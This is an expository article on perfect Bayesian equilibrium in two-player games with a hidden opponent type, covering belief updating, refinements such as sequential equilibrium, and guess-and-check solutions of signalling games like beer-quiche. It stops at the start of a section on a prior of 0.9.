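# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in finite two-player games with an unknown opponent type, and its computation by backward induction

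## Games in which one player does not know the opponent's type

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies to games with several rounds in which some player does not know something about another. For example, a firm may not know its rival's costs, or a seller may not know how much a buyer would pay. The uninformed player draws conclusions from the other's moves, and the other player, knowing this, may choose moves partly to influence those conclusions. A PBE specifies both what each player would do at every point of the game and what each would believe there. It refines the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

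In the simplest case, only one of the two players has private information. This information, called the player's type, is fixed at the start, determines that player's payoffs or options, and often affects the opponent's payoffs too. The player who knows the type is called the informed player, and the opponent the uninformed player.

Take a market with one established firm, the incumbent, and one firm that might enter it. In round 1 the entrant enters or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent decides in round 2 whether to fight, by starting a price war, or to accommodate, by sharing the market. The entrant is either strong or weak, with equal chances, and only the entrant knows which. This is a variant of a game in Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2005), a textbook chapter, with these payoffs:

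| Course of play | Strong entrant | Weak entrant | Incumbent facing a strong entrant | Incumbent facing a weak entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −10 | −20 | 0 | 60 |

The entrant is the informed player, with type *k* (strong or weak) and move *i* (enter or stay out). The incumbent is the uninformed player, with move *j* (fight a price war or accommodate). Fighting is better for the incumbent than accommodating only against a weak entrant, where it gives a payoff of 60 instead of 50.

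### Harsanyi's chance move

Until the late 1960s, game theory had no good way to handle such a market. The incumbent's choice depends on its beliefs about the entrant's strength, the entrant's choice depends on its beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this infinite regress for the theory's slow progress and proposed a way around it. In his approach, a lottery at the start of the game draws the type from a probability distribution that both players know, and only one player sees the result. The other player then knows all the rules of the game and lacks only the outcome of one chance move.

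In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information, whose players do not know the rules or the payoffs, into a game of complete but imperfect information, whose players know the rules but have not seen every earlier move. Theorists already knew how to model games of the second kind, such as card games. The lottery need not be a real event. Harsanyi also interpreted it as a process that draws the players themselves from populations with a known mixture of types, as if the incumbent faced a firm picked at random from all those that might enter its market.

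The device also covers uncertainty about the opponent's options. Suppose the incumbent does not know whether the entrant has the cash to build a second factory. Harsanyi treated the option as open to every entrant and gave the cash-poor type such a low payoff from using it that it never would. This turns uncertainty about options into uncertainty about payoffs, so one chance move can represent both.

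This approach assumes that the prior, the distribution behind the lottery, is common knowledge. When several players each hold private information, this is a strong assumption because everyone's private estimates have to fit together as parts of a single distribution. Harsanyi devoted much of the third part of the work to cases where they do not. The assumption is weaker with one informed player. The entrant already knows its own type, so the only estimate involved is the incumbent's, and the prior can be whatever the incumbent believes. The entrant must still know that estimate, and the incumbent must know that it does. If the entrant were unsure of the estimate, the incumbent would have a type too.

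### The tree, and what each player can see

The tree of the market game begins with the chance move, which has two branches, strong and weak, each with probability 1/2. The entrant chooses at the end of each branch. Staying out ends the game. If the entrant enters, the incumbent chooses, and either of its two choices ends the game, so the tree has six endings.

The incumbent has two positions in this tree but cannot tell them apart, because it sees the entry but not the lottery. Positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. The incumbent therefore has one information set, containing both positions. The entrant has two, each containing one position, so it can act differently when strong and when weak.

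Perfect recall means that players never forget what they once knew or did. An entrant would violate it by learning its type, entering, and then forgetting its type before a later decision. A bridge partnership also violates it when an analyst treats the two partners as one player, because that player sees one hand when making one bid and the other hand when making the next.

Both firms see every move except the lottery. The moves that both have observed so far form the public history, which is empty at the start of round 1 and is either "enter" or "stay out" at the start of round 2. The lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* call games of this kind Bayesian extensive games with observable actions. In these games, chance picks the types first, and everyone sees every later move. The horizon *T* is the number of the last round, here 2. It is often easier to count the rounds left, *n*,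 which is 2 when the entrant moves and 1 when the incumbent does.

A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each move at each of a player's information sets. For the entrant it consists of two numbers, σ(enter | strong) and σ(enter | weak), where σ(*i* | *k*) is the probability that type *k* plays *i*. For the incumbent it is one number, the probability of fighting after an entry. Players could also randomise once, before the game, over complete plans. An entrant might toss a coin between "enter whatever my type" and "stay out whatever my type", or between "enter only if strong" and "enter only if weak". Either coin makes each type enter half the time, as does the behaviour strategy that sets both numbers to 1/2. The incumbent meets only one type, so it cannot tell these strategies apart. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every such randomisation over plans has an equivalent behaviour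 strategy if and only if the player has perfect recall.

### Learning from a move

The public belief, *p*, is the probability distribution over types that follows from the prior, the public history and the strategies. With two types a single number describes it, and here *p* will stand for the probability that the entrant is strong. At the start *p* equals the prior, 1/2. After a move *i*, Bayes' rule gives the new value:

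new *p*(*k*) = *p*(*k*) × σ(*i* | *k*) ÷ (the sum of *p*(*k′*) × σ(*i* | *k′*) over all types *k′*)

The numerator is the probability that the entrant has type *k* and plays *i*, and the denominator is the total probability that it plays *i*.

Suppose that the entrant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong entrant always enters while a weak one enters a quarter of the time. The probability that the entrant is strong and enters is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability that it is weak and enters is 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125. An incumbent that sees an entry therefore believes the entrant is strong with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent can be sure that it is weak. The incumbent's average belief that the entrant is strong, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5. This equals the prior, as it does for any strategy the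 entrant uses.

The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test. The lecture notes *Games of Incomplete Information* work through a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that comes back positive for 99% of the ill and 2% of the healthy. A positive result raises the probability of illness to only about 0.5%, because healthy people far outnumber the ill. The 99% and 2% are properties of the test that a laboratory can measure in advance, whereas the corresponding probabilities in the market, 1 and 1/4, are the entrant's strategy, which it chooses with the incumbent's reaction in mind.

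### Backward induction when the type is in the open

If both players saw the result of the lottery, the game would have perfect information, meaning that every information set is a single position, and ordinary backward induction would solve it. Backward induction starts with the last decisions, finds the best move at each, and assigns the resulting payoffs to that position as if the game ended there. It then repeats this one round earlier, and continues to the beginning.

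Against a strong entrant, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 50 from accommodating, so it accommodates. The strong entrant, moving one round earlier, therefore gets 40 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. Against a weak entrant, the incumbent gets 60 from fighting and 50 from accommodating, so it fights. The weak entrant would therefore get −20 from entering, so it stays out.

No step of the calculation depended on how play had reached a position or how likely it was to get there. The procedure also extends beyond strict perfect information to games in which players move simultaneously in each round, provided that nobody holds private information. Each round is then a small game to solve instead of a single choice. The history that all players share can serve as the state from which to work backwards, as Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) put it in *Dynamic Games with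 Asymmetric Information*.

When the lottery is hidden again, the incumbent's last decision covers two positions, and the best move differs between them. Fighting brings 0 with probability *p* and 60 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 60(1 − *p*), while accommodating brings a sure 50. So the incumbent should fight if *p* is below 1/6 and accommodate if it is above. At the prior of 1/2, fighting would bring only 30 on average. But the prior is the right belief only if strong and weak entrants enter equally often, which the tree alone does not determine.

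### Threats that subgame perfection misses

Backward induction also exposes empty threats. Suppose the incumbent's payoff from fighting a weak entrant falls from 60 to 1, so that a price war is a bad choice against either type, and the lottery is public again. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, both types stay out because the incumbent would fight any entry. The entrant cannot gain by entering, since it would lose 10 or 20. The incumbent cannot gain by changing its plan, since no entry occurs and the plan never affects its payoff. But if entry did occur, fighting would leave the incumbent 49 or 50 worse off than not fighting.

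The standard remedy is subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single position, contains everything that can follow, and does not split any information set. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. When both players know the type, each entry starts a subgame in which the incumbent chooses between a payoff of 50 and a smaller one, so the threat fails the requirement.

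When the entrant's type is hidden, subgame perfection does not rule out the same threat. The implausible equilibrium, in Rasmusen's phrase, "escapes elimination by a technicality". No subgame starts at the incumbent's information set, because the set contains two positions. None starts at the entrant's position either, because the part of the tree below "strong" contains only one of the incumbent's two positions and so splits the information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, where the threat is part of a Nash equilibrium.

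Longer games have the same problem. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that when payoffs depend on an initial chance move that some player has not seen, the only subgame is usually the original game, even if the players observe all of each other's moves. A market game with a hundred rounds would typically have one subgame, just like the one with two. However, if only a strong entrant could build a second factory, building it would reveal the type, and an ordinary subgame would start there. Selten came to regard his first definition of perfect equilibrium as inadequate for unreached parts of a game, and wrote in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that "the earlier use of the word 'perfect' was premature".

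To rule out the threat, we have to ask what the incumbent believes when it sees an entry. Fighting yields 1 − *p*, which is at most 1, and accommodating yields 50, so the incumbent does better by accommodating whatever the value of *p*. The threat survived only because the incumbent did not have to justify it by a belief. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs a required part of an equilibrium at every information set, including those that play never reaches, and PBE shares this basic idea.

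### The circle

In the original game, where fighting a weak entrant brings 60, the incumbent's best reply depends on its belief about the entrant's type, which in turn depends on which types enter. If only the strong type enters, as happens when the type is public, the incumbent takes any entrant to be strong and accommodates. The weak type would then earn 40 by entering, so it would not stay out. If only the weak type enters, the incumbent takes any entrant to be weak and fights, so the weak type would do better to stay out. If both types enter, the belief stays at 1/2, the incumbent accommodates, and neither type gains by staying out. The strategies and belief in this third case form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

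Ouyang and colleagues call this the circular dependence between strategies and beliefs, and they trace it to signalling, in which a player's moves reveal private information. Without signalling, there is no circular dependence. If chance drew a new type independently in every round, the incumbent would learn nothing useful about later rounds from an entrant's move. One could then work out all the beliefs first and find the strategies afterwards by backward induction. This does not work when a type lasts for the whole game, because every move may be evidence about how the same opponent will behave later.

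For such games, Rasmusen advises picking a plausible set of strategies, working out the beliefs and checking whether any player would deviate, adding that "Algorithms are not useful". Three guesses were enough for the market game, but in a game of ten rounds each guess must cover every round at once. The best move in round 10 depends on the players' beliefs at that point, which depend on the strategies in rounds 1 to 9. Those strategies depend in turn on what the players expect to happen in round 10. A calculation therefore cannot start at the last round, because the beliefs are not yet known, or at the first, because the value of each move is not yet known.

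## What a perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires

We have to state strategies and beliefs together to avoid this circularity. Game theorists call the combination an assessment, which consists of a behaviour strategy for each player and, for every information set, a probability distribution over the positions in it. Mailath (2018), in the graduate textbook *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, calls the collection of these distributions a system of beliefs.

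An assessment of the market game consists of four numbers: the probability that a strong entrant enters, the probability that a weak entrant enters, the probability that the incumbent fights an entry, and the incumbent's belief *p* that an entrant is strong. The entrant's beliefs need no number because each of its information sets contains a single position.

All versions of PBE require strategies to be optimal given the beliefs, and beliefs to follow Bayes' rule as long as play follows the strategies. They differ over what a player may believe after a move to which the strategies assign zero probability.

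### Optimal play given beliefs

Sequential rationality means that each player's strategy is optimal from every information set onward. At an information set *h*, the player to move can expect

payoff at *h* = the sum, over all positions *x* in *h*, of μ(*x* | *h*) × *V*(*x*)

Here μ(*x* | *h*) is the probability that the player assigns to being at *x*, and *V*(*x*) is the player's average payoff if play continues from *x* according to the strategies. This average weights the payoff at each ending by the product of the probabilities of the moves that lead there from *x*. An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every *h*, the player who moves cannot raise the sum by switching to another strategy, given the belief there and the opponent's strategy. The new strategy may change later moves as well as the current one.

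If the players take turns and observe every move, the positions in an uninformed player's information set differ only in the opponent's type. The belief μ is then the public belief *p*, and the sum runs over types *k*. An informed player of type *k* knows its position and maximises its continuation value. In the market game, the sum is the incumbent's expected payoff from fighting, 60(1 − *p*), which it compares with a certain payoff of 50.

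### Beliefs on and off the path

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that play reaches position *x* under the strategies, and let *P*(*h*) be the sum of *P*(*x*) over all positions *x* in *h*. On path, where *P*(*h*) is positive, Bayes' rule requires μ(*x* | *h*) = *P*(*x*) ÷ *P*(*h*). Off path, this fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Weak PBE requires only sequential rationality and Bayes' rule on path, so it leaves off-path beliefs unrestricted.

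The market game has a weak PBE besides the one in which both types enter and the incumbent accommodates. In this second equilibrium, neither type enters, and the incumbent would fight any entry, believing that an entrant is strong with probability 0.1. Given that belief, fighting would bring 60 × 0.9 = 54 on average, more than the 50 from accommodating, and an entrant would lose 10 or 20, depending on its type. Neither player therefore gains by deviating. Any belief up to 1/6 would support the same behaviour, and since no entry occurs, the incumbent never sees evidence against its belief. Every stricter definition of PBE also accepts this equilibrium.

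Other beliefs are harder to accept. Suppose the incumbent knows the entrant's type, but the entrant also chooses a small or large plant when it enters, and the incumbent has to respond before it learns the plant's size.

| Course of play | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 100 |
| Small plant, incumbent accommodates | 40 | 50 |
| Small plant, incumbent fights | −10 | 0 |
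| Large plant, incumbent accommodates | 20 | 50 |
| Large plant, incumbent fights | −20 | 60 |

The small plant is better for the entrant whatever the incumbent does. In the only Nash equilibrium of the subgame that starts with entry, the entrant chooses the small plant and the incumbent accommodates. So in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters and earns 40.

Yet there is a weak PBE in which the entrant stays out. The entrant's strategy is to stay out and, if it did enter, to build the small plant. The incumbent's strategy is to fight, because it believes that any entrant has built the large one. The incumbent's choice is optimal given its belief, and the entrant's is optimal given that the incumbent would fight. Entry has probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path does not restrict the incumbent's belief. But the belief contradicts the entrant's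 strategy, which is to build the small plant if it enters.

Wolitzky (2024) identifies this and two other defects of weak PBE in *Equilibrium Refinements*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The other two are that players need not update by Bayes' rule once play has left the equilibrium path, and that a player can signal facts that the player does not know.

Joel Watson's paper *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) contains an example of the third defect, which can be recast as a sale. A product is good or bad with equal probability, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The seller picks a public test, and the buyer sees the test and its result. Buying a good product is worth 1 to the buyer, buying a bad one is worth −2, and not buying is worth 0. The seller only wants to make a sale. The best test for the seller passes every good product and half of the bad ones. A product that passes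 is then good with probability 2/3, so the buyer breaks even on average and is willing to buy, and the seller makes a sale with probability 3/4.

There is nevertheless a weak PBE in which the seller chooses a perfectly accurate test and sells only half the time. The seller avoids the lenient test because the buyer would respond to it by concluding that the product was certainly bad, even if it passed. This belief treats the seller's choice of test as evidence of the product's quality, although the seller knows nothing about that quality.

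### Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, proposed a stricter concept for finite games in which chance draws the players' types independently and everyone observes all later moves. Watson sums up its restrictions on beliefs in three conditions, which become quite simple with two players and one hidden type.

The players must keep updating by Bayes' rule even after a move that has probability zero in equilibrium. Take the equilibrium in which nobody enters, and suppose that a firm enters anyway and the incumbent then believes *p* = 0.1. Add a round before the incumbent responds, in which a strong entrant would certainly advertise and a weak one would do so half the time. If the incumbent sees an advertisement, *p* must rise to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18. This is above 1/6, so the incumbent no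 longer wants to fight. In a weak PBE, it could keep its belief at 0.1 and fight.

Bayes' rule does not determine the new belief only when the observed move had probability zero given the current belief. For example, if an incumbent is certain that the entrant is weak and the entrant then makes a move that only a strong entrant would make, the formula divides zero by zero, and the incumbent may give up its certainty and form a new belief.

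A player's move must not signal what that player does not know. The belief about a player's type may depend on the public history before the latest round and on that player's own move in the latest round, but not on the opponent's move in that round. With one informed player, only that player's moves *i* can change *p*. A price war leaves *p* unchanged, even if the incumbent started it by mistake, because the incumbent does not know the type.

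Fudenberg and Tirole also require beliefs about different players' types to be independent. This condition always holds when only one player has a hidden type.

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium is a stronger concept that places a further requirement on beliefs. It considers strategies that give every possible move a positive probability, as if players sometimes made mistakes. Play can then reach every information set, so Bayes' rule gives a belief at each. As the mistakes become rarer and the strategies approach the equilibrium, these beliefs must approach those in the assessment. The belief of 0.1 in the market game meets this requirement. If a strong entrant enters by mistake with probability ε and a weak one with probability 9ε, the incumbent's belief that an entrant is strong is 0.5ε ÷ (0.5ε + 4.5ε) = 0.1, however small ε becomes.

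According to Wolitzky's slides, Fudenberg and Tirole proved that their PBE coincides with sequential equilibrium if the game has two stages or if each player has at most two types. With one hidden type that takes two values, the two concepts therefore agree over any number of rounds.

An example with three types shows why they can differ in longer games. Suppose an entrant can be strong, medium or weak, and its move in round 1 has convinced the incumbent that it is weak. In round 2, a strong or medium entrant would advertise on radio or television with equal probability, and a weak one would not advertise. Either advertisement would therefore surprise the incumbent. Under Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions, the incumbent may conclude from a radio advertisement that the entrant is strong and from a television advertisement that it is medium.

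Such beliefs are impossible in a sequential equilibrium. Strong and medium entrants could have reached round 2 only through mistakes in round 1, so their relative probability depends on how likely each type's mistake was. Both types choose between radio and television in the same way, so their relative probability is the same after either advertisement. The problem cannot arise with only two types, because only one of them can have probability zero. It also cannot arise with only two stages, because the only belief to update is the prior, which gives every type a positive probability.

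### Six definitions in order of strength

PBE has no agreed definition outside games with observed moves. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, rank six concepts. Each one in the table is strictly more demanding than the one above it, and all six require sequential rationality.

| Concept | Restriction on beliefs | What a player may still believe |
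|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | Bayes' rule on path | Anything off path, even what contradicts the opponent's strategy |
| Almost PBE | Bayes' rule from any information set to the later ones that it leads to with positive probability | Conflicting explanations of one surprise, at information sets that do not follow each other |
| Conditional probability PBE | One common system of conditional probabilities for the whole game | That the mistakes of different players are connected |
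| No signalling of what one does not know | In addition, no connection between a player's mistake and facts unknown to both that player and the observer | That a mistake is connected with facts that only the observer knows |
| Strategic independence | No connection of that kind either | Some beliefs that no sequence of independent mistakes would produce |
| Sequential equilibrium | Limits of beliefs under small independent mistakes | Anything that some such sequence produces |

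Almost PBE, a concept from Mailath's textbook, already implies subgame perfection. It rules out the incumbent's belief that the entrant built a large plant, because the entrant's strategy is to build a small one and its plant decision leads to the incumbent's information set with probability one.

Conditional probability PBE can rule out beliefs that almost PBE allows when the informed player moves twice in a row. Suppose that neither type enters in equilibrium, and that any entrant would toss a coin to choose a red or blue shop sign before the incumbent responded. The sign carries no information about strength. Almost PBE still allows the incumbent to believe that an entrant with a red sign is strong and one with a blue sign is weak, because the incumbent has no information set between the entry and the sign at which it must form a single belief. Conditional probability PBE rules this out.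 Merotto and Wolitzky prove that the two concepts coincide in games where everyone knows the exact position at the start of each stage, but a hidden type that lasts for several rounds violates that condition.

A conditional probability system assigns a probability to every event given every non-empty event, including events that should never happen. These probabilities must obey the chain rule. If *A* lies inside *B* and *B* inside *C*, the probability of *A* given *C* is the probability of *A* given *B* times that of *B* given *C*. Such a system is unwieldy. The original market game has only six endings, but they form 63 non-empty events, and for each of these the system must give the probabilities of all 64 events, 4,032 numbers in total.

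Merotto and Wolitzky's main theorem replaces the system with ranked probabilities, which assign two numbers to each position and ending. The market game has eleven positions and endings in total, so 22 numbers are enough. The first number is a rank, a whole number that measures how surprising it would be to reach that position or ending. The second is a probability relative to the others of the same rank. The ranks work like an ordered list of theories about how the game is being played. When events refute one theory, the players move on to the next.

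In the equilibrium where nobody enters, the start of the game has rank 0 and probability 1. The positions "strong" and "weak" each have rank 0 and probability 1/2. A move that the strategy plays with positive probability leaves the rank unchanged and multiplies the position's probability by the move's probability, so "strong, stays out" has rank 0 and probability 1/2. A move with probability zero raises the rank, and the strategy does not determine the new probability. "Strong, enters" and "weak, enters" might both have rank 1, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

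An analyst finds the belief at an information set by keeping only the positions with the lowest rank there and dividing each one's probability by their total. After an entry, this gives the incumbent a belief of 0.1 that the entrant is strong. If "strong, enters" had rank 2, that belief would be 0. An assessment fits some conditional probability system exactly when ranks and probabilities of this kind exist, so the analyst can check the assessment position by position.

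Under these rules, the incumbent cannot hold the beliefs about radio and television advertisements, because each type's position carries its rank and probability forward. The general concept of no signalling in the table, which includes the common system, also rules out these beliefs, so it is somewhat stricter than Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions for games with observed moves.

### Plausibility orders and plain consistency

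Two other proposals do not fit neatly into this ranking. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, starts from a plausibility order rather than probabilities. The order ranks all histories from most to least plausible and permits ties. Adding a move to a history can never make it more plausible. At every decision, at least one move preserves plausibility, and a move that preserves it at one history in an information set preserves it at all of them. Chance moves always preserve it.

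Such an order must then match the assessment. The strategies must give positive probability to exactly the moves that preserve plausibility, and in each information set the player must give positive probability to exactly the most plausible positions. AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose theory of belief revision motivates the approach.

Under this test, too, an incumbent who sees an entry must believe the plant is small. The entrant's strategy gives the small plant probability one, so "enter, small" is as plausible as "enter", while "enter, large" is less plausible. Bonanno's PBE adds sequential rationality and Bayes' rule among the positions the test does not exclude. Every such equilibrium is subgame perfect, and every sequential equilibrium is a PBE in this sense. Because the plausibility order is purely qualitative, some algorithms search for it separately from the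 probabilities.

Watson's condition, plain consistency, applies to one pair of a player's successive information sets at a time. It concerns cases where a player has independent beliefs about two things and then learns something about each. Suppose a player expects one opponent to choose *c*, *d* or *e* with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then learns that this opponent did not choose *c* and that a second opponent made a move of probability zero. Bayes' rule can't be applied to the combined event, which has probability zero, but it can still be applied to the first opponent's choice, giving 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4 for *d* and 3/4 for *e*. Plain consistency requires these values, whereas conditional probability PBE also accepts any others.

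However, plain consistency does not link a player's beliefs at two information sets when neither leads to the other, so neither concept is stricter than the other. Plain consistency does rule out the buyer's suspicion of the lenient test, and it also applies to games with infinitely many moves, where Kreps and Wilson's definition does not work.

Papers often do not state which definition of PBE they use. Watson looked at ten articles on communication, evidence, information design or mechanism design in the five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One did not formally define the PBE it used, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game.

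### Whether mistakes must be independent

In a sequential equilibrium, mistakes at different information sets are independent. An investment game from Merotto and Wolitzky illustrates this. Firms A and B decide at the same time whether to invest, and firm C decides after seeing B's choice but not A's. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2; otherwise it earns 0. In equilibrium all three invest and earn 3/2 each.

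Suppose that C sees that B has not invested. If A has invested, C gains 1/2 by investing, and if A has not, C loses 1/2. In a sequential equilibrium, C must still believe that A invested, because B's slip is unrelated to anything A did, so C invests. In a conditional probability PBE, C may suspect that some shock hit both A and B, and stay out.

The argument for independence is that B could not see A's choice, so nothing B did could depend on it. Merotto and Wolitzky reply that the players may have communicated, or been affected by a common shock, in ways that the model leaves out. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a suitable sequence of independent mistakes exists. Kreps and Wilson were unsure whether their condition was intuitive and tried to justify it by a more natural property. Kreps and Ramey showed in 1987 that this justification was wrong and concluded, as Bonanno quotes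 them, that "no single alternate notion of 'consistent beliefs' seems ideal".

The argument from shocks also has a weakness. In a conditional probability PBE, players always expect their opponents to follow the equilibrium strategies from now on, so a shock can have disrupted both A and B in the past but cannot affect future play. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988) studied the case where shocks may also change future play. The resulting concept is very permissive and no longer implies subgame perfection.

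There are also intermediate positions. Suppose that in equilibrium nobody invests, that B can invest a little or a lot, and that C sees A's choice and whether B invested, but not how much. If B invests, the no-signalling condition lets C's belief about the amount depend on A's choice, even though B does not know that choice. Strategic independence, a condition that Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed in 1996, does not allow this.

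The dispute is much smaller in games with two players, one hidden type and observed moves. The main remaining question is whether a mistake by the uninformed player may change *p*. Chance fixed the entrant's costs before the incumbent moved, and the incumbent never saw them, so the incumbent's mistake is hardly evidence about them. A modeler who believes the two have a common cause, such as a recession that weakens entrants and unsettles incumbents, can add it to the game as a chance move. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions are therefore a reasonable standard for these games.

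### Checking one move at a time

Sequential rationality requires a strategy to do at least as well as every alternative, including plans that change many moves at once. An incumbent that faces ten decisions in a row with two options at each has 1,024 plans. By the one-shot deviation principle, if a player cannot gain at any information set by changing only the move there, the player cannot gain by changing several moves either. Checking the incumbent's strategy therefore takes only ten comparisons.

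To see why, take a plan that departs from the strategy at several decisions, and consider the last round in which it does so. After that round the plan follows the strategy, so each departure there changes a single move. By assumption, undoing such a departure does not lower the player's payoff, given the belief at that point. It does not lower the payoff measured from an earlier decision either, because that payoff is the average of the payoffs at the later information sets, weighted by the probability of reaching each. Undoing every departure in the last round leaves a plan with one fewer round of departures. Because the game is finite, repeating this step removes all the departures without ever lowering the payoff. The strategy is therefore at least as good as the plan.

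The averaging works only if Bayes' rule produces the later beliefs from the earlier belief. Watson calls the necessary condition minimal consistency, which requires a player to update on an opponent's moves by Bayes' rule whenever those moves had positive probability, even if the player has departed from their own strategy.

Without this condition, the principle can fail. Suppose that an incumbent with *p* = 1/2 plans to accommodate, which is worth 50. It could instead build a new factory and then choose between a luxury product, worth 140 against a strong entrant and 0 against a weak one, and a cheap product, worth 0 against a strong entrant and 80 against a weak one. Suppose also that, after building, the incumbent would be certain that the entrant was weak. Almost PBE and conditional probability PBE both allow this change in belief, because building has probability zero under the incumbent's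 strategy.

Given the new belief, the cheap product is the better choice, so the strategy prescribes it. At the start, building the factory and then following the strategy is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 80 = 40, less than 50. No change to a single move raises the expected payoff, but building the factory and choosing the luxury product is worth 70, so the strategy is not sequentially rational. This problem does not arise under Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions, because the incumbent's own move cannot change *p*.

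### Existence

Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, and therefore an equilibrium in each of the weaker senses in the table. The proof that Wolitzky outlines treats each information set as a separate player with the original player's payoffs, and requires every move to be played with at least some small probability ε, as if by mistake. Nash's theorem guarantees that this restricted game has an equilibrium. Play reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines every belief.

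As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, because strategies and beliefs are lists of finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. In the limit, no player can gain at any information set by changing a single move. The beliefs are limits of beliefs under independent mistakes, so the one-shot deviation principle applies, and no player can gain by changing several moves either. The limit is therefore a sequential equilibrium, though it may involve mixed strategies.

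The argument depends on the game being finite. If a player can choose any price between 0 and 100, no strategy gives every price a positive probability, so the definition of small mistakes cannot be applied. Myerson and Reny (2020) developed a replacement for a class of games with infinitely many moves.

A game can have more than one sequential equilibrium. In the market game, the equilibrium in which both types enter is sequential, and so is the one in which neither does. The second is a family of equilibria, one for each belief up to 1/6, all with the same outcome. Game theorists have proposed further refinements for choosing among such equilibria in signalling games, based on which type would have had the most reason to make the unexpected move.

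## Solving for strategies and beliefs together in a two-stage game

The market game is a signalling game. Signalling games are the smallest class of games in which strategies and beliefs depend on each other. The informed player learns its type *k* and makes one move *i*. The uninformed player sees the move, replies with *j*, and the game ends. The handbook chapter *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) uses the sale of a second-hand car as an example. The seller knows whether the car is good and decides how many months of repairs to cover. The buyer sees this warranty and names a price. A long warranty costs more to give on a bad car, so the buyer can learn something from its length.

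An equilibrium is separating if each type chooses a different move, so the move reveals the type. It is pooling if all types choose the same move, which leaves the belief at the prior. In a semi-separating equilibrium, moves only partly reveal the type, usually because one type mixes between a move that only it uses and a move that another type also uses.

Five steps find the equilibria of a signalling game:

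1. For every belief *p*, find the uninformed player's best reply. The beliefs at which the best reply changes are the cut-offs.
2. Guess which types use which moves.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to get the belief after each move in use, and take the reply to it from step 1.
4. Check that no type would gain by switching to another move in use. A type that mixes must be indifferent between its moves.
5. For each unused move, look for a belief whose best reply keeps every type from switching to it.

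If step 4 or 5 fails, the guess was wrong and the analyst tries another. Rasmusen advises this guess-and-check method, and Magazinnik teaches it in *Lecture 7*, a set of MIT slides. Step 5 leaves a lot of freedom, because even sequential equilibrium allows any belief after an unused move in a signalling game.

### Beer and quiche

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published the best-known example in 1987. The informed player is strong or weak and has beer or quiche for breakfast. The uninformed player sees the breakfast and decides whether to start a fight. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. The informed player earns 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. The uninformed player earns 1 for fighting a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

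| Course of play | Strong type | Weak type | Uninformed player facing a strong type | Uninformed player facing a weak type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, no fight | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Beer, fight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiche, no fight | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Quiche, fight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the informed player is strong. The uninformed player's expected payoff is 1 − *p* from fighting and *p* from not fighting. The uninformed player therefore fights if *p* < 1/2 and does not fight if *p* > 1/2. If *p* = 1/2, any probability of fighting is a best reply.

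Let *b* be the probability of a fight after beer and *q* the probability of a fight after quiche. The strong type gets 3 − 2*b* from beer and 2 − 2*q* from quiche, so it is willing to eat quiche only if *b* is at least *q* + 1/2. The weak type gets 2 − 2*b* from beer and 3 − 2*q* from quiche, so it is willing to drink beer only if *q* is at least *b* + 1/2.

Each type can choose beer for certain, choose quiche for certain, or mix, which makes nine possible guesses. In four of them, the strong type sometimes eats quiche and the weak type sometimes drinks beer. These four fail because they would require *b* and *q* each to be higher than the other, which is impossible.

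Two more guesses fail whatever the prior. In the first, the strong type drinks beer and the weak type eats quiche. Breakfast then reveals the type, so the uninformed player fights after quiche but not after beer. The weak type gets 1 from quiche but would get 2 from beer, so it would switch. This separating guess would hold if avoiding a fight were worth only 0.8, because the weak type would then get 0.8 from beer and stay with quiche. In the second, the weak type eats quiche and the strong type mixes. Only the strong type ever drinks beer, so no fight follows beer. The strong type would get 3 from beer and at most 2 from quiche, so it would not mix.

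Three candidate equilibria remain: both types drink beer, both eat quiche, or the strong type drinks beer while the weak type mixes between beer and quiche. Which of these are equilibria depends on the prior.

### A prior of 0.9

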